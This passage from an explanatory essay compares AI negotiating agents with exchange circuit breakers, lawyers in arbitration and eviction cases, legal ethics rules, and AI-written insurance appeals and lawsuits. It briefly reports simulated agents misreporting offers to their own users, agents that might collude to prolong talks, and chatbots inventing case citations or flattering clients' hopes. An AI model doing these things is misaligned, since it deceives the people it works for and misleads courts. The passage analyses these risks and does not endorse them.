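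Exchanges limit such failures with circuit breakers, rules that stop trading when a price moves too far too fast. In Taiwan, the system postpones trading in a share if the next trade would be more than 3.5 percent away from the average price of the previous five minutes, according to The Taiwan Monthly. If the average is $10.00, a trade at $9.60 has to wait. The pause gives people time to check for news and buyers time to return.

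A circuit breaker can't distinguish a malfunction from a justified fall, so it sometimes stops people from selling when they have good reason to. Traders who expect a halt may also rush to sell before it comes. Taiwan's limit follows recent prices, so it would miss a slow spiral. A share that fell 3 percent every five minutes would lose about 30 percent in an hour without triggering it. The bookseller that raised its price by about 25 percent at a time would have triggered it immediately.

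Batch auctions might also help with crashes. In a letter to the American futures regulator, Budish and colleagues argued that batching would lead market makers to offer more shares near the current price, so a sudden sale would move the price less. Jagannathan (2019), in *On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks*, agreed that batching could soften crashes, but found that auctions one second apart would barely change trades and prices if traders sent the same orders. The benefit would therefore have to come from longer intervals or from traders sending different orders.

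### What would carry over to personal agents

Personal agents will also compete for things that often go to whoever asks first, such as concert tickets and cheap flats. An agent can check for these every second, so the first people to use one would gain a great deal. As with job applications, the advantage would disappear once everybody did, and anyone without an agent would have almost no chance. Sellers may have to race as well, since some buying agents accept the first offer they receive.

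A ticket office could collect requests for a day and process them together. But if it used a batch auction, as an exchange would, the tickets would go to the highest bidders. That method is fine for trading firms that all want the same $90, but it would exclude poorer fans from concerts and poorer tenants from cheap flats. A lottery would remove both the race and the advantage of money, as long as the office could stop one person's agent from entering a thousand times.

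Agents built on the same few models would also tend to react alike, and at machine speed. If thousands of them responded to a falling bicycle price by selling at once, they could push it down further, much as the programs did in 2010. Owners could also copy each other's instructions. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes bargaining as a game in which people first choose their agents' goals and the agents then negotiate. It warns of a "race to the bottom" that destroys surplus, such as when a bicycle's seller and buyer both hold out for too much and the sale fails.

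Races over microseconds probably would not carry over to personal agents. A sniper can know within microseconds that an offer is 9 cents too low because the same share, or something closely tied to it, has a public price elsewhere. To judge a used bicycle, an agent needs to look at the photographs and perhaps ask about the gears, so a ten-microsecond lead is worthless. A ten-minute lead could be worth a lot, though, when somebody lists a collector's bicycle for $60.

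Share trading also has relatively few venues where the rules would need to change. American shares trade on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues, and a price change on one starts races on the rest, but the same regulator can set rules for all of them. Online shops and classified sites have no equivalent regulator, so a site that held its sales for an hourly draw might lose customers to one that sold immediately. Whoever runs the queue can also profit from it. Aldridge notes that on some blockchains, the operators who decide the order of transactions use that power to trade ahead of others. A marketplace that sold priority to some agents would be profiting from its control of the queue in much the same way.

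Nobody could halt a price spiral between agents on several unrelated sites either, since, as Baronchelli points out, no common authority covers them all. The owners would have to set their own circuit breakers. The seller could tell her agent to stop and ask her before it changes its price by more than a fifth in a day. This would protect her from the worst mistakes even if no other owner did the same, and the sale of a used bicycle can usually wait for her answer.

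## What changes when both sides hire a lawyer

A client who hires a lawyer may be paying for an advantage that disappears once the other side hires one too. Some of the best evidence comes from pay disputes between New Jersey's towns and their police and fire unions. A side that hired a lawyer when the other had none won much more often. When both had one, the results were about the same as when neither did.

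*Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl, 2013) examines 814 of these disputes from 1978 to 1995. Each side submitted a final offer for the pay rise, and an arbitrator had to choose one of the two. The paper also brings together earlier research on dismissals of union workers, on civil claims in Pittsburgh over matters such as debts and injuries, and on child custody in California. In the table, the "first side" is the union, the person making the claim or the mother.

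| | No lawyers | First side only | Other side only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay disputes the union won | 59% | 81% | 29% | 55% |
| Dismissal cases the union won | 57% | 75% | 46% | 65% |
| Share of the claim awarded in Pittsburgh | 60% | 82% | 24% | 65% |
| Cases where the mother got physical custody | 75% | 86% | 49% | 65% |

### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

The New Jersey disputes seem to follow the same pattern as the case of the two bicycle owners who each paid $3 for a better agent. Suppose the union asks for a 7 percent rise, the town offers 5 percent, and the force has 20 officers. After adjusting for the offers, Ashenfelter and colleagues estimate that a lawyer raises either side's chance of winning by about 25 percentage points. That is worth a quarter of the two-point difference, or half a percent of pay. They value a permanent 1 percent rise at $2,000 to $3,000 per officer,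 so half a percent for 20 officers is worth around $25,000. The union's lawyer cost about $5,000 and the town's up to $15,000. Each side gains by hiring a lawyer, but if both do, the expected rise hardly changes and together they spend up to $20,000.

The Pittsburgh claims fit less neatly. A claimant's lawyer traditionally takes a third of the award. If the defendant has no lawyer, a claimant who hires one keeps 55 percent of the claim, compared with 60 percent without one, so the claimant has no reason to hire first. The defendant does if the claim is large enough for the savings to cover the fee, because a lawyer cuts the expected award from 60 percent of the claim to 24 percent. The claimant can then keep 43 percent instead of 24 by hiring a lawyer too. Both sides still end up with lawyers, and both are worse off than if neither had one.

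In the New Jersey cases, both sides had lawyers 30 percent of the time in 1978 and 67 percent of the time from 1990 to 1995, mostly because the towns caught up with the unions. To avoid this, some employers and unions elsewhere have agreed to settle certain grievances through expedited arbitration, which usually bars lawyers. Two people with AI agents would find such an agreement harder to enforce, because neither could see which model helped write the other's letters, whereas anyone can see whether a lawyer is in the room.

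In the early years, lawyers also brought the two sides closer together. From 1978 to 1983, towns with a lawyer offered about 0.6 percentage points more than towns without one. Ashenfelter and colleagues think the lawyers were correcting unrealistic hopes. The effect later vanished, perhaps because the towns had learned what arbitrators would accept. AI may be having the opposite effect on some clients. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* complain that clients who consult it expect too much and second-guess their lawyers, though lawyers have an interest in saying so.

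### Strong cases may attract lawyers

The same pattern could appear even if lawyers made no difference. Suppose each side hires a lawyer only when it expects to do well. The disputes where only the union has a lawyer would then be those where its case is strong, and the union would win most of them. When both sides hired lawyers, the case would probably be close, and the results would fall in the middle, as they do in the table.

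The objection is most serious for child custody. Nearly every mother in the California data wanted custody, but many fathers may not have, and a father who hired a lawyer probably did. The objection is weaker for pay disputes. Ashenfelter and colleagues point out that a lawyer can strengthen a weak pay case by persuading the client to make a more reasonable offer, so lawyers have less reason to turn such clients away. The yearly figures also weaken the objection. When towns' use of lawyers rose by 10 percentage points relative to the unions', the towns won about 5 percentage points more often. Differences in the strength of individual cases would not obviously explain that increase, although other things also changed over those 18 years.

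Only random assignment can separate the effect of having a lawyer from the effect of the case itself. Researchers have randomly assigned lawyers to tenants facing eviction, but not to their landlords. The claim that lawyers on opposing sides cancel each other out still rests on comparisons like the ones in New Jersey.

### Lawyers who help enemies cooperate

*Disputing Through Agents* (Gilson and Mnookin, 1994) argues that lawyers can also help their clients escape a prisoner's dilemma. In its example, two people dispute $100, and each holds some documents that would hurt their own case. If both hand everything over, the judge awards each $50. If both hide what they can, each spends $15 to force out part of what the other hid and ends up with $35. If only one hides documents, that person gets $70 and the other gets $15. If the two distrust each other, both will hide documents.

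Suppose some lawyers are known for always handing documents over, and both clients' choices of lawyer become public before the case begins. Starting with a cooperative lawyer is safe, because a client who sees that the other side has hired a combative one can switch to one too at little cost. If both clients hire cooperative lawyers, each gets $50. Once the case is under way, neither can easily switch, because a new lawyer would have to learn the whole case at the client's expense. The lawyers have a reason to stay cooperative even if their clients ask them not to, since clients pay extra for that reputation and a lawyer who withheld documents would lose it.

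This works only if somebody notices the cheating. Gilson and Mnookin think the opposing lawyer usually would, even without enough proof to convince a court, and could warn colleagues. But the two lawyers might cooperate against their clients by dragging out a case while both bill by the hour. Each client relies on their own lawyer to report the other lawyer's misconduct, so the clients might never find out. An AI company that charged for every message would have a similar reason to let its agents keep talking.

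Gilson and Mnookin looked for evidence among divorce lawyers in California. Mnookin talked with 20 of them at a retreat, and the researchers interviewed five members of an elite association in depth. The five all knew each other and largely agreed on who was cooperative and who was a fighter. The cooperative lawyers exchanged documents informally when they faced each other, and some turned away clients who wanted a battle. Divorce practice seemed harsher in Los Angeles and New York, where there are too many lawyers to all know each other. The sample was small and the lawyers were partly describing themselves, and Gilson and Mnookin call the evidence only suggestive.

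An experiment with 86 Harvard law students gives firmer support to part of the argument. In *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?* (Croson and Mnookin, 1997), students chose a "lawyer" to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for them, for real money. When the choice was final, 17.5 percent chose the lawyer that always cooperated. When students could switch after learning that the other side's lawyer was not cooperative, 76.1 percent chose the cooperative lawyer. Of the 46 students who could switch, 26 ended up in pairs where both lawyers always cooperated. Random pairing in the first group would have put about one student in forty in such a pair.

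The "lawyers" in the experiment were fixed rules, so their commitments could not be broken. The experiment therefore leaves out the hardest part of the theory, which is explaining why anyone should trust a human lawyer's reputation. But the fixed rules make it more relevant to software, because a maker could build an agent that always discloses certain facts and let outsiders test whether it does.

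However, users could easily switch AI agents, which would be a problem. A client who leaves a human lawyer halfway through a case has to pay the next one to catch up, but the user of a cooperative AI agent could collect the other side's documents, paste them into a ruthless agent and carry on a minute later. To make the original choice of agent binding, both sides would need to put up something they would lose by switching, such as a deposit.

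### Lawyers who have to quit if talks fail

Stuart Webb, a divorce lawyer in Minnesota, started collaborative law in 1990. Both spouses and both lawyers sign a contract to share relevant information and negotiate a settlement. If the talks fail and either spouse goes to court, both lawyers must withdraw.

Suppose each spouse has paid a lawyer $8,000 by the time the talks break down. Each then has to pay a new lawyer to learn the case. The original lawyers can't earn anything from the trial, which removes one reason for them to stir up conflict but may also lead them to recommend a poor settlement over none.

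The threat also puts more pressure on the poorer spouse. Someone with $500,000 in savings can afford a second lawyer, while someone with $10,000 may have to accept whatever is on offer. Most couples who try collaborative law do settle, but so do most divorcing couples, and those who choose collaborative law are probably on better terms to begin with. The high settlement rate is therefore weak evidence that the rule works.

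AI agents would need a version of the rule that covers the case file as well as the representative, because making an agent withdraw would do little good if its successor could read every message in the case. The two sides would have to agree in advance that nothing they disclosed could be used in court, and someone would have to be able to enforce the agreement.

### Why regular litigants have an advantage

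Gilson and Mnookin describe lawyers who deal with each other repeatedly on behalf of clients who meet only once. In many disputes, one of the clients also faces similar cases regularly. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the legal scholar Marc Galanter divides litigants into repeat players, such as insurers and large landlords, and one-shotters, such as an injured driver or a tenant. Repeat players know from experience how similar cases end, already have specialists, and get to know the court's staff. They can also accept a loss in one case if their approach gives better results over hundreds.

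Galanter argues that a party with many similar cases can shape precedents, the past rulings that guide later ones, by choosing which cases to settle. Suppose a landlord with 500 flats charges a dubious fee of $100 a year on each, and one tenant sues. A loss could cost the landlord $50,000 a year. If the tenant has a good case, the landlord can offer her $5,000 to drop it. Her lawyer would be right to advise her to accept, since she pays the fee on only one flat. The landlord then waits for a tenant with a weak case and takes that one to judgment. Over time the rulings favour landlords, even though every tenant who settled did well.

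A good lawyer for each tenant would not fix this, because the landlord can choose which cases to settle when each lawyer is loyal to only one client. A company whose AI agents handled thousands of tenants' disputes would know as much as the landlord about how such disputes usually end. It could also spot a case worth fighting for other tenants' sake, but advising the tenant in that case to refuse the $5,000 would be disloyal unless she understood why and agreed.

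### What a lawyer is worth to a tenant

Legal representation is extremely unequal in eviction courts. In the county that includes Memphis, Tennessee, 91 percent of landlords have a lawyer, compared with 5 percent of tenants (Caspi and Rafkin, 2024, *Legal Assistance for Evictions*). Courts and charities rarely have enough free lawyers for everyone, so researchers can fairly assign them by lottery.

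In an early experiment in New York City, courts ruled against 22 percent of tenants with a lawyer and 51 percent of tenants without one, as Seron and colleagues reported in *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants* (2001).

James Greiner, Cassandra Pattanayak and Jonathan Hennessy later ran two trials in Massachusetts to test whether a full lawyer is better than limited help. In the first, in a district court, legal-aid lawyers helped nearly all the tenants fill in their court forms, and a lottery decided who was also offered a lawyer for the whole case. About two thirds of those offered one kept their homes, compared with about one third of the others. The second trial was in a specialised housing court, where tenants without a full lawyer could use a "lawyer for the day". *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) found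 no statistically significant benefit from the offer of a full lawyer there, and tenants in the two groups were equally likely to keep their homes.

J-PAL's *Legal Representation and Housing Court Cases in the United States*, a summary from a research centre specialising in randomised trials, suggests some explanations. The limited help in the housing court may have been very good, or the court's forceful mediators may have left lawyers little to do. The lawyers' style may also have mattered. Slides by Greiner describe the district court lawyers as "aggressive, confrontational, scary" and the housing court lawyers as deal-brokers.

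If style was the reason, it complicates the case for cooperative lawyers. Gilson and Mnookin show how two clients can do better together, but a tenant who wants to keep a home may need a lawyer the landlord would rather not face. The comparison can't establish that style was the reason, because the district court programme also sought out and screened its clients, while the housing court tenants came forward themselves, and each trial had fewer than 200 cases.

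The larger Memphis trial suggests that what a lawyer can offer matters more than the lawyer's presence. Caspi and Rafkin offered lawyers to 307 tenants and compared them with 833 others. Having a lawyer lowered the share of tenants with an eviction judgment after six months by 22.5 percentage points, from 61 percent. During the first part of the trial, however, lawyers helped clients apply to a $100 million public fund that paid overdue rent. After the fund closed, lawyers still prevented some quick evictions, but the six-month effect shrank to 8 points and was no longer statistically significant. Given the margin of error, the true effect without the fund could be anywhere from zero to 21 points. In a survey that only 39 percent of the tenants contacted answered, lawyers also made little difference to bargaining outside court.

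In terms of the bicycle sale, the fund improved the tenants' outside option, and the lawyers mostly helped them use it. Without the fund, a landlord who was owed three months' rent had a strong case no matter who represented the tenant. An AI agent may therefore help a tenant more by finding a grant than by writing a brilliant defence.

Even after the fund had closed, tenants would have needed an average of $691 in cash to give up a lawyer, about twice what the lawyer cost. Most said a lawyer would reduce their stress, while fewer said a lawyer could defeat the eviction. An AI agent might save someone from reading a landlord's letters, but it is less clear whether it would be as reassuring as a person in the courtroom.

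Better representation for tenants may also raise other tenants' rents. Collinson, Humphries and colleagues (2024) estimate that after New York City began to guarantee free lawyers in eviction cases, advertised rents rose by $22 to $38 a month within two years, and by more where evictions had been common. A landlord who expects evictions to take longer has reason to charge all tenants for the risk, including those who never go to court.

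### What a lawyer may not do for a client

Lawyers owe their clients loyalty within limits set by professional rules, which most American states base on the American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct*. Lawyers must keep information about a client's case confidential, with narrow exceptions such as preventing a death. They can't represent both sides of the same lawsuit, even if both clients agree. For many lesser conflicts they need the client's informed consent in writing, and one lawyer's conflict usually extends to the whole firm.

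Someone other than the client may pay a lawyer only if the client agrees and the payer does not interfere with the lawyer's judgment. A similar rule for AI agents would have covered Riedl and Desai's example, in which a deal between the agent's maker and a seller steered the user's purchase. The user would have had to know about the deal and accept it, and even then the agent could not have let the deal determine the purchase.

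A lawyer may not make a false statement of material fact to the other side, but may bluff about price. If the bicycle's seller would accept $40, her lawyer may say she won't go below $60. According to the official comment on the rule, negotiators do not ordinarily treat such remarks as statements of fact. But the lawyer may not say that worn-out gears are new, and generally may not invent a rival buyer.

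Bluffing may deceive people who are new to bargaining and AI agents, some of which take what they read at face value. In those cases, the usual defence that everyone expects bluffing, so it deceives nobody, is doubtful. In Pan and colleagues' simulations, some agents presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit, which lawyers' standards would mostly allow. Agents that misreported offers to their own users broke a more basic rule, since lawyers must keep their clients accurately informed.

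Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to be honest with the other side, which seems to leave it less room to bluff than lawyers have. An honest agent can still refuse to discuss the lowest offer its client would accept, but it has to refuse every time. If it answers when the minimum is high and refuses when the minimum is low, the other side can infer from a refusal that the minimum is low.

Lawyers don't have to volunteer every fact that would help an opponent, but they must hand over evidence when the court's rules require it. *The Case for Cooperation*, a statement from the Sedona Conference, an American legal institute, argues that lawyers can be open at that stage and still fight hard for a client. Lawsuits now involve so many electronic records that, without this openness, the two sides spend their money searching for documents and never reach the real dispute.

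### What Anthropic asked the law firms

The *Financial Times* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had asked law firms about loyalty and fair outcomes. According to Colliander, the questions range from haggling over goods to customer-service disputes and pay negotiations. The newspaper's story relies on unnamed people who know the company's thinking, and 凤凰网 notes that Anthropic declined to comment, so the story is evidence of what the company is considering but doesn't show what it will release.

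Colliander compares the signed document that Anthropic has explored to a power of attorney. The other side could check it before relying on the agent's word, which would address Hobbes's warning about dealing with an actor whose authority is unknown. But if the document contained all the agent's instructions, the buyer of the bicycle would learn that the seller will accept $40. The seller would need one page to show the buyer, saying that the agent may sell the bicycle until Friday, and a private page for the rest of her instructions. Lawyers already work this way, since their opponents know whom they represent but not what the client would settle for.

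A signature also proves little if the user has not read the document, and most people sign long terms without reading them. If Anthropic writes the document, the rules might protect the company from complaints better than they protect the user from a bad deal.

Lawyers could give Anthropic a fairly clear answer about how often an agent should check with its user. Under the *Model Rules*, the client decides whether to settle, and the lawyer must pass on offers promptly unless the client has already said what would be acceptable. Software agents could follow the same rule. The seller's agent could haggle above $40 and accept a price in that range without asking her. If the buyer proposed something the seller had not considered, such as paying in instalments, the agent would stop and send her the offer in the buyer's own words. Forwarding the original would also guard against the false reports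 that Pan and colleagues found.

Lawyers' practice is a weaker guide to how suspicious an agent should be. Lawyers can often take an opponent's factual statements seriously because a lie could end the opponent's career. An AI agent usually has no such assurance about the agent it meets. Suspecting everything would ruin good deals, but the agent can adjust its suspicion to the kind of statement. It can look up a claimed retail price. It can have a claim about the gears written into the contract, with a refund if the claim is false. It should give little weight to a remark about the other side's lowest price and ignore any text meant to give it new instructions.

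### Rules without a licence

Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that the legal and policy frameworks for AI agents that make deals did not yet exist. The rules for lawyers are an obvious model, but many of them work because a lawyer who breaks them can lose a licence, a reputation or a lot of money.

The maker of an AI agent can keep each user's instructions confidential by storing them where no other agent can read them, which can be more reliable than a busy law firm trying to stop its staff from talking. But lawyers' clients also have legal privilege, which generally stops a court from forcing a lawyer to reveal what a client said in confidence to get advice. Messages to an AI agent may not have this protection. If a seller tells her agent that she knows the gears are failing, the buyer might be able to use that message as evidence in a lawsuit.

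The ban on false statements can be enforced only if there is someone to punish for breaking it. A state can disbar a lawyer who invents a rival buyer, but a software agent has no license to revoke. A fine would have to fall on the user who ordered the lie or the maker whose model produced it without being asked. A court could tell which of them was responsible only from a record of the user's instructions, and that may be the best argument for a signed mandate.

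Reputation could carry over from lawyers to AI agents better than a licence. Gilson and Mnookin argue that a law firm is often more trustworthy than a lawyer who works alone, because one member's misconduct damages everyone's reputation, which gives the firm reason to watch its members. Millions of agents built on one model share a reputation in the same way, and people would soon learn if the model often lied. For that to help in a negotiation, though, the other side has to know which model it faces and which limits the user can't remove. Otherwise a ruthless user can benefit from the model's reputation while telling it to behave differently.

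The maker also has to be willing to lose customers. The cooperative divorce lawyers could turn away a client who wanted a fight because no single client paid for most of their practice. Gilson and Mnookin contrast these lawyers with an audit firm that earned more than 40 percent of its revenue from one insurer and missed a huge fraud there. An AI maker can easily refuse one user who wants an agent that lies, but would find it harder to refuse a retailer that brought in 40 percent of its revenue.

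## Insurance appeals and court claims written by AI on both sides

Few people would hire a lawyer over a $900 medical bill. Most pay it or go without the treatment, so American insurers and courts have only had to handle a small fraction of possible disputes. An AI model can now write an appeal or a lawsuit in minutes, and the institutions that receive them are starting to use AI to respond.

### One request for treatment

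In prior authorization, an insurer must approve a treatment before it starts. PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026), a report on a workshop with hospitals, insurers and technology companies, gives the example of a doctor who requests 18 sessions of physiotherapy when the insurer's guideline supports only 12. The doctor's software can draft the justification and fill in the form, while the insurer's software sorts the requests and helps staff decide. In a survey of 93 insurers cited in KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), 84 percent used AI or machine learning for some part of their work. Many insurers don't document how accurate their models are, according to Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*.

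The insurer approves 12 sessions and refuses six, which would cost the patient $900. She gives the refusal letter and her policy to an AI tool, which searches medical research and drafts an appeal. CityView reports that the free service Counterforce Health has a second AI that phones the insurer to pursue the appeal. If the insurer refuses again, she can often go to an independent reviewer, whose decision binds the insurer.

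KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives the largest insurers' 2025 results for non-urgent requests, excluding prescription drugs.

| Type of insurance | Requests refused | Refusals reversed when patients or doctors appealed |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage (private plans, mostly for people over 65) | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes) | 14% | 47% |
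| Plans sold on HealthCare.gov | 18% | 43% |

If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Government inspectors have suggested that this makes those insurers check their refusals more carefully, which may help explain the 67 percent.

Insurers also refuse to pay for treatment that patients have already had. In 2024, HealthCare.gov insurers denied 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks, or 19 percent of such claims, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). Patients appealed about three in a thousand of these denials and won about a third of the appeals, so roughly one denial in a thousand was reversed on appeal. At least 5,881 cases went to an independent reviewer. In an earlier KFF survey, only 34 percent of people with such plans knew they had a right to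 independent review.

These figures don't show that a third of all denials were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

### How well the appeal tools work

Claimable's co-founder told TIME (2026) that the company, which charges about $50 per appeal, has a success rate of 80 percent. He said 75 percent in WABE's *AI-powered tool Claimable helps patients fight insurance claim denials*. In GrepBeat's *Durham-Based Counterforce Health Uses AI to Appeal Insurance Claim Denials* (2025), Counterforce put its rate at just over 50 percent, compared with 40 percent for appeals in general.

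These numbers come from the companies themselves and are hard to interpret. Claimable handles only 28 conditions and 90 treatments, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*, and it may have chosen ones where appeals tend to succeed. Insurers also reverse many denials when no such tool is used. *Variation in medical claim denials* found that insurers eventually reversed about half of their initial denials of doctors' claims and about two thirds of those for hospital inpatients.

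The quality of the letter may not matter much. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025), a paper on predicting the outcome of appeals, remarks that some reviewers pay little attention to letters. If so, the tools would help mainly by getting more people to appeal. For example, if a tool raised the chance of winning an appeal from 40 to 50 percent, someone who would have appealed anyway would gain 10 percentage points, while someone who would have given up would gain 50.

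### Lawsuits and human reviewers

Patients' families have also gone to court over insurers' software. In 2023 the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth, alleging that a tool called nH Predict had overridden doctors and ended nursing care too early. The company denies that the tool makes coverage decisions, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. In February 2025 a judge let part of the case proceed. The judge also excused the families from finishing Medicare's appeals process first, because the delay could irreparably harm patients, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents. That August, the two sides were still disputing whether the company could amend its defence,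 as *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows.

Lawmakers have moved faster. In Medicare Advantage, a health professional must review any denial based on medical necessity, and the insurer can't rely on software that ignores the patient's circumstances. KFF lists similar state laws. Illinois doesn't let an algorithm alone refuse care as medically unnecessary, and Texas regulators can inspect an insurer's system at any time. But state rules probably don't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most workers insured through their job. The Trump administration also wants Congress to override many state AI laws.

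Requiring a human to approve each denial doesn't guarantee that anyone reviews the claim carefully. DistilINFO reports that a lawsuit against the insurer Cigna alleges its doctors used an algorithm to deny claims in large batches without looking at individual cases. A doctor who has a minute per file will probably follow the software nearly every time.

Medicare is testing AI review of certain treatments in six states, and the companies that run the reviews often receive a share of the savings from the care they refuse, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AI is coming to Medicare claims*. This gives them a stronger incentive to refuse care than a 1.5 percent commission gives an estate agent to hurry a sale.

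### When complaining costs almost nothing

When an appeal took hours of work, people mostly appealed if they cared a lot and expected to win. This limited the number of appeals without anyone having to decide which ones deserved attention. Effort also limited the number of public comments that government agencies received. But it was a poor test of merit, because the work also stopped people who were too ill to write or didn't know their rights.

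Suppose an insurer refuses 10,000 requests for care worth $500 each, 3,000 of them wrongly. The table shows what might happen when AI makes appealing almost free. It assumes that each review costs the insurer $45, the middle of PHTI's estimate for one round of prior authorization, and that reviewers always decide correctly.

| | Appealing takes hours | Appealing is almost free |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 100 | 2,000 |
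| Valid appeals | 60 (60%) | 900 (45%) |
| Weak appeals | 40 | 1,100 |
| Cost of review | $4,500 | $90,000 |
| Care restored to patients | $30,000 | $450,000 |

The average appeal gets weaker, yet 15 times as many patients get the care they were owed. Reading an appeal is worth the cost as long as

share of appeals that are valid × value of the care > cost of a review.

If reviewing an appeal costs $45 and the care in dispute is worth $500, at least 9 percent of appeals must be valid for the reviews to correct as much in wrongful denials as they cost. For a $60 bill, the share rises to 75 percent, so large numbers of appeals over small sums can cost more to review than the errors they correct are worth.

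The insurer, however, pays for both the reviews and the care, so its bill rises by $505,500. If it keeps its old review budget of $4,500, it has $2.25 per appeal, which pays for software but not for a doctor. It could also add a barrier, such as a fee or a compulsory phone call. A fee refunded to people who win would mostly deter weak appeals, but someone with no money to spare might not risk it even with a good case.

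The insurer could instead stop refusing valid requests, but in the example it has little reason to. Even when appeals are almost free, only 900 of the 3,000 wrongly refused patients appeal, so a wrong refusal still saves the insurer an average of about $337 after review costs. A regulator would have to charge around $1,120 for each reversed refusal to remove that saving.

Some participants in PHTI's workshop described "bot wars", in which the two sides' software exchanges messages and multiplies the work on each request. A round costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the doctor's side $20 to $30, so three rounds over the six physiotherapy sessions would cost the two sides about $210 in total. AI may make each round cheaper, but PHTI found no sign that the health system as a whole was saving money.

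An arms race over billing can hurt people who never joined it. AI tools that take notes during appointments help doctors record more complex cases, which pay better. Some insurers have begun to respond by cutting payments across the board. These cuts also reduce pay for doctors who still write notes by hand and never received the higher payments.

Some insurers are trying to settle the question before refusing coverage. During the appointment, their software would tell the doctor that 12 sessions can go ahead immediately and what evidence would justify the other six. In a trial at the Cleveland Clinic, one such system for prescriptions cut appeals by 88 percent, according to its maker. These systems can prevent disputes over missing paperwork, but the doctor and the insurer may still disagree about whether a patient needs 18 sessions.

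Appeals also may not get weaker as they multiply. A study of independent reviews in New York found that both the number of cases and the share won by patients were rising, Healthcare Dive reports. The study doesn't show whether AI contributed to either increase.

### More lawsuits without lawyers

Federal courts provide better evidence of what happens when writing becomes easier. For two decades, about 11 percent of civil cases, excluding prisoners' suits, involved someone without a lawyer. Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) finds that the share reached 16.8 percent in fiscal year 2025. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, while the number in which everyone had a lawyer did not fall. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) finds that self-representation grew most in suits that depend heavily on drafting.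 Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on random samples of complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. It flagged 1 percent of those from 2023 and 18 percent of those from early 2026. It wrongly flagged one of 800 complaints from before ChatGPT.

AI looks like a likelier explanation than consumer debt for most of the rise in people going to court without lawyers. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts objects in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that the evidence doesn't prove AI caused the rise, because consumer debt and defaults also grew in these years and could have had the same effect. But people who fall behind on debts usually end up as defendants, and the number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly. Almost all of the growth came from people who chose to sue. Cohen-Sasson (2026) reports in *The New Pro Se* that the share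 of self-represented plaintiffs who asked the court to waive its fee also fell, from 42 to 36 percent.

As in the insurance example, strong and weak cases both seem to have increased. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, Shah and Levy found that settlements rose from about 390 to more than 900 a quarter, and dismissals by a judge rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. The mix of outcomes hardly changed, which suggests that the new cases were not much worse than the old ones. But a settlement doesn't prove that a claim was good, because a company may pay a plaintiff $5,000 to avoid spending $20,000 in legal fees to get a hopeless case dismissed.

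Cohen-Sasson's results are less encouraging. Complaints with signs of AI writing cited more law than others, with 6.0 citations per 1,000 words compared with 4.4. Judges dismissed 61 percent of them and 54 percent of the rest, and the people who filed them were no more likely to win. About four in five of these complaints came from people who had not appeared in the data before, so a few serial litigants can't explain the pattern.

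The two studies are compatible, because if about 14 percent of complaints have a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher, the overall rate rises by only about one point. Cohen-Sasson's method detects a recognisable AI style, so it would miss people who asked a chatbot for advice and then wrote the complaint in their own words. The results may therefore describe careless use better than AI use in general.

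Neither study checked whether the cited cases exist. Chatbots sometimes invent them. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. A chatbot can invent a case in a second, but the judge and the other side may each spend ten minutes establishing that it isn't real. To reduce this risk, Claimable restricts its software to a selected collection of studies, laws and earlier appeals.

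The extra cases have not yet caused measurable delays in federal courts. Self-represented cases take about as long as before, but by mid-2025 they averaged 23.3 docket entries (filings, orders and other recorded steps) in the first 180 days, up from 16.9. The average for cases with lawyers also rose, from 18.2 to 22.5. Because the number of self-represented cases grew too, total entries in those cases rose by 158 percent per court. Courts can't easily expand or automate as an insurer would, because Congress sets the number of judges and current guidance bars judges from drafting opinions with AI. State and local courts hear more than 90 percent of American cases and may be under more strain, but Shah and Levy have not yet measured them.

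Opponents also bear part of the cost. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that defends employers, counted 49 percent more employment suits by people without lawyers in 2025, according to Strom's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (2026).

### Do chatbots make it harder to settle?

Lawyers complained to Law360 that AI gives clients unrealistic hopes and that clients bring them irrelevant or inaccurate case law. One possible cause of the unrealistic hopes is that chatbots draw on verdicts that made headlines, as lawyers argue in Bloomberg Law's *AI Legal Misinformation Is Hurting Injury and Bankruptcy Clients*. Another may be chatbots' friendly, validating tone, which researchers worry reinforces false beliefs, according to New Law Journal's *JUSTICE research finds AI chatbot chaos* (2026). The article also reports that one in six people in Britain with a recent legal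 dispute had used a chatbot to discuss it or draft a complaint.

Suppose an injury claim would win $50,000 on average at trial, and a trial would cost each side $10,000. The claimant should accept anything over $40,000, and the defendant should pay anything under $60,000. If a chatbot convinces the claimant that her claim is worth $80,000, she will hold out for at least $70,000, and they won't settle because the defendant will pay no more than $60,000. They can settle only if her estimate exceeds the defendant's by no more than $20,000, their combined trial costs.

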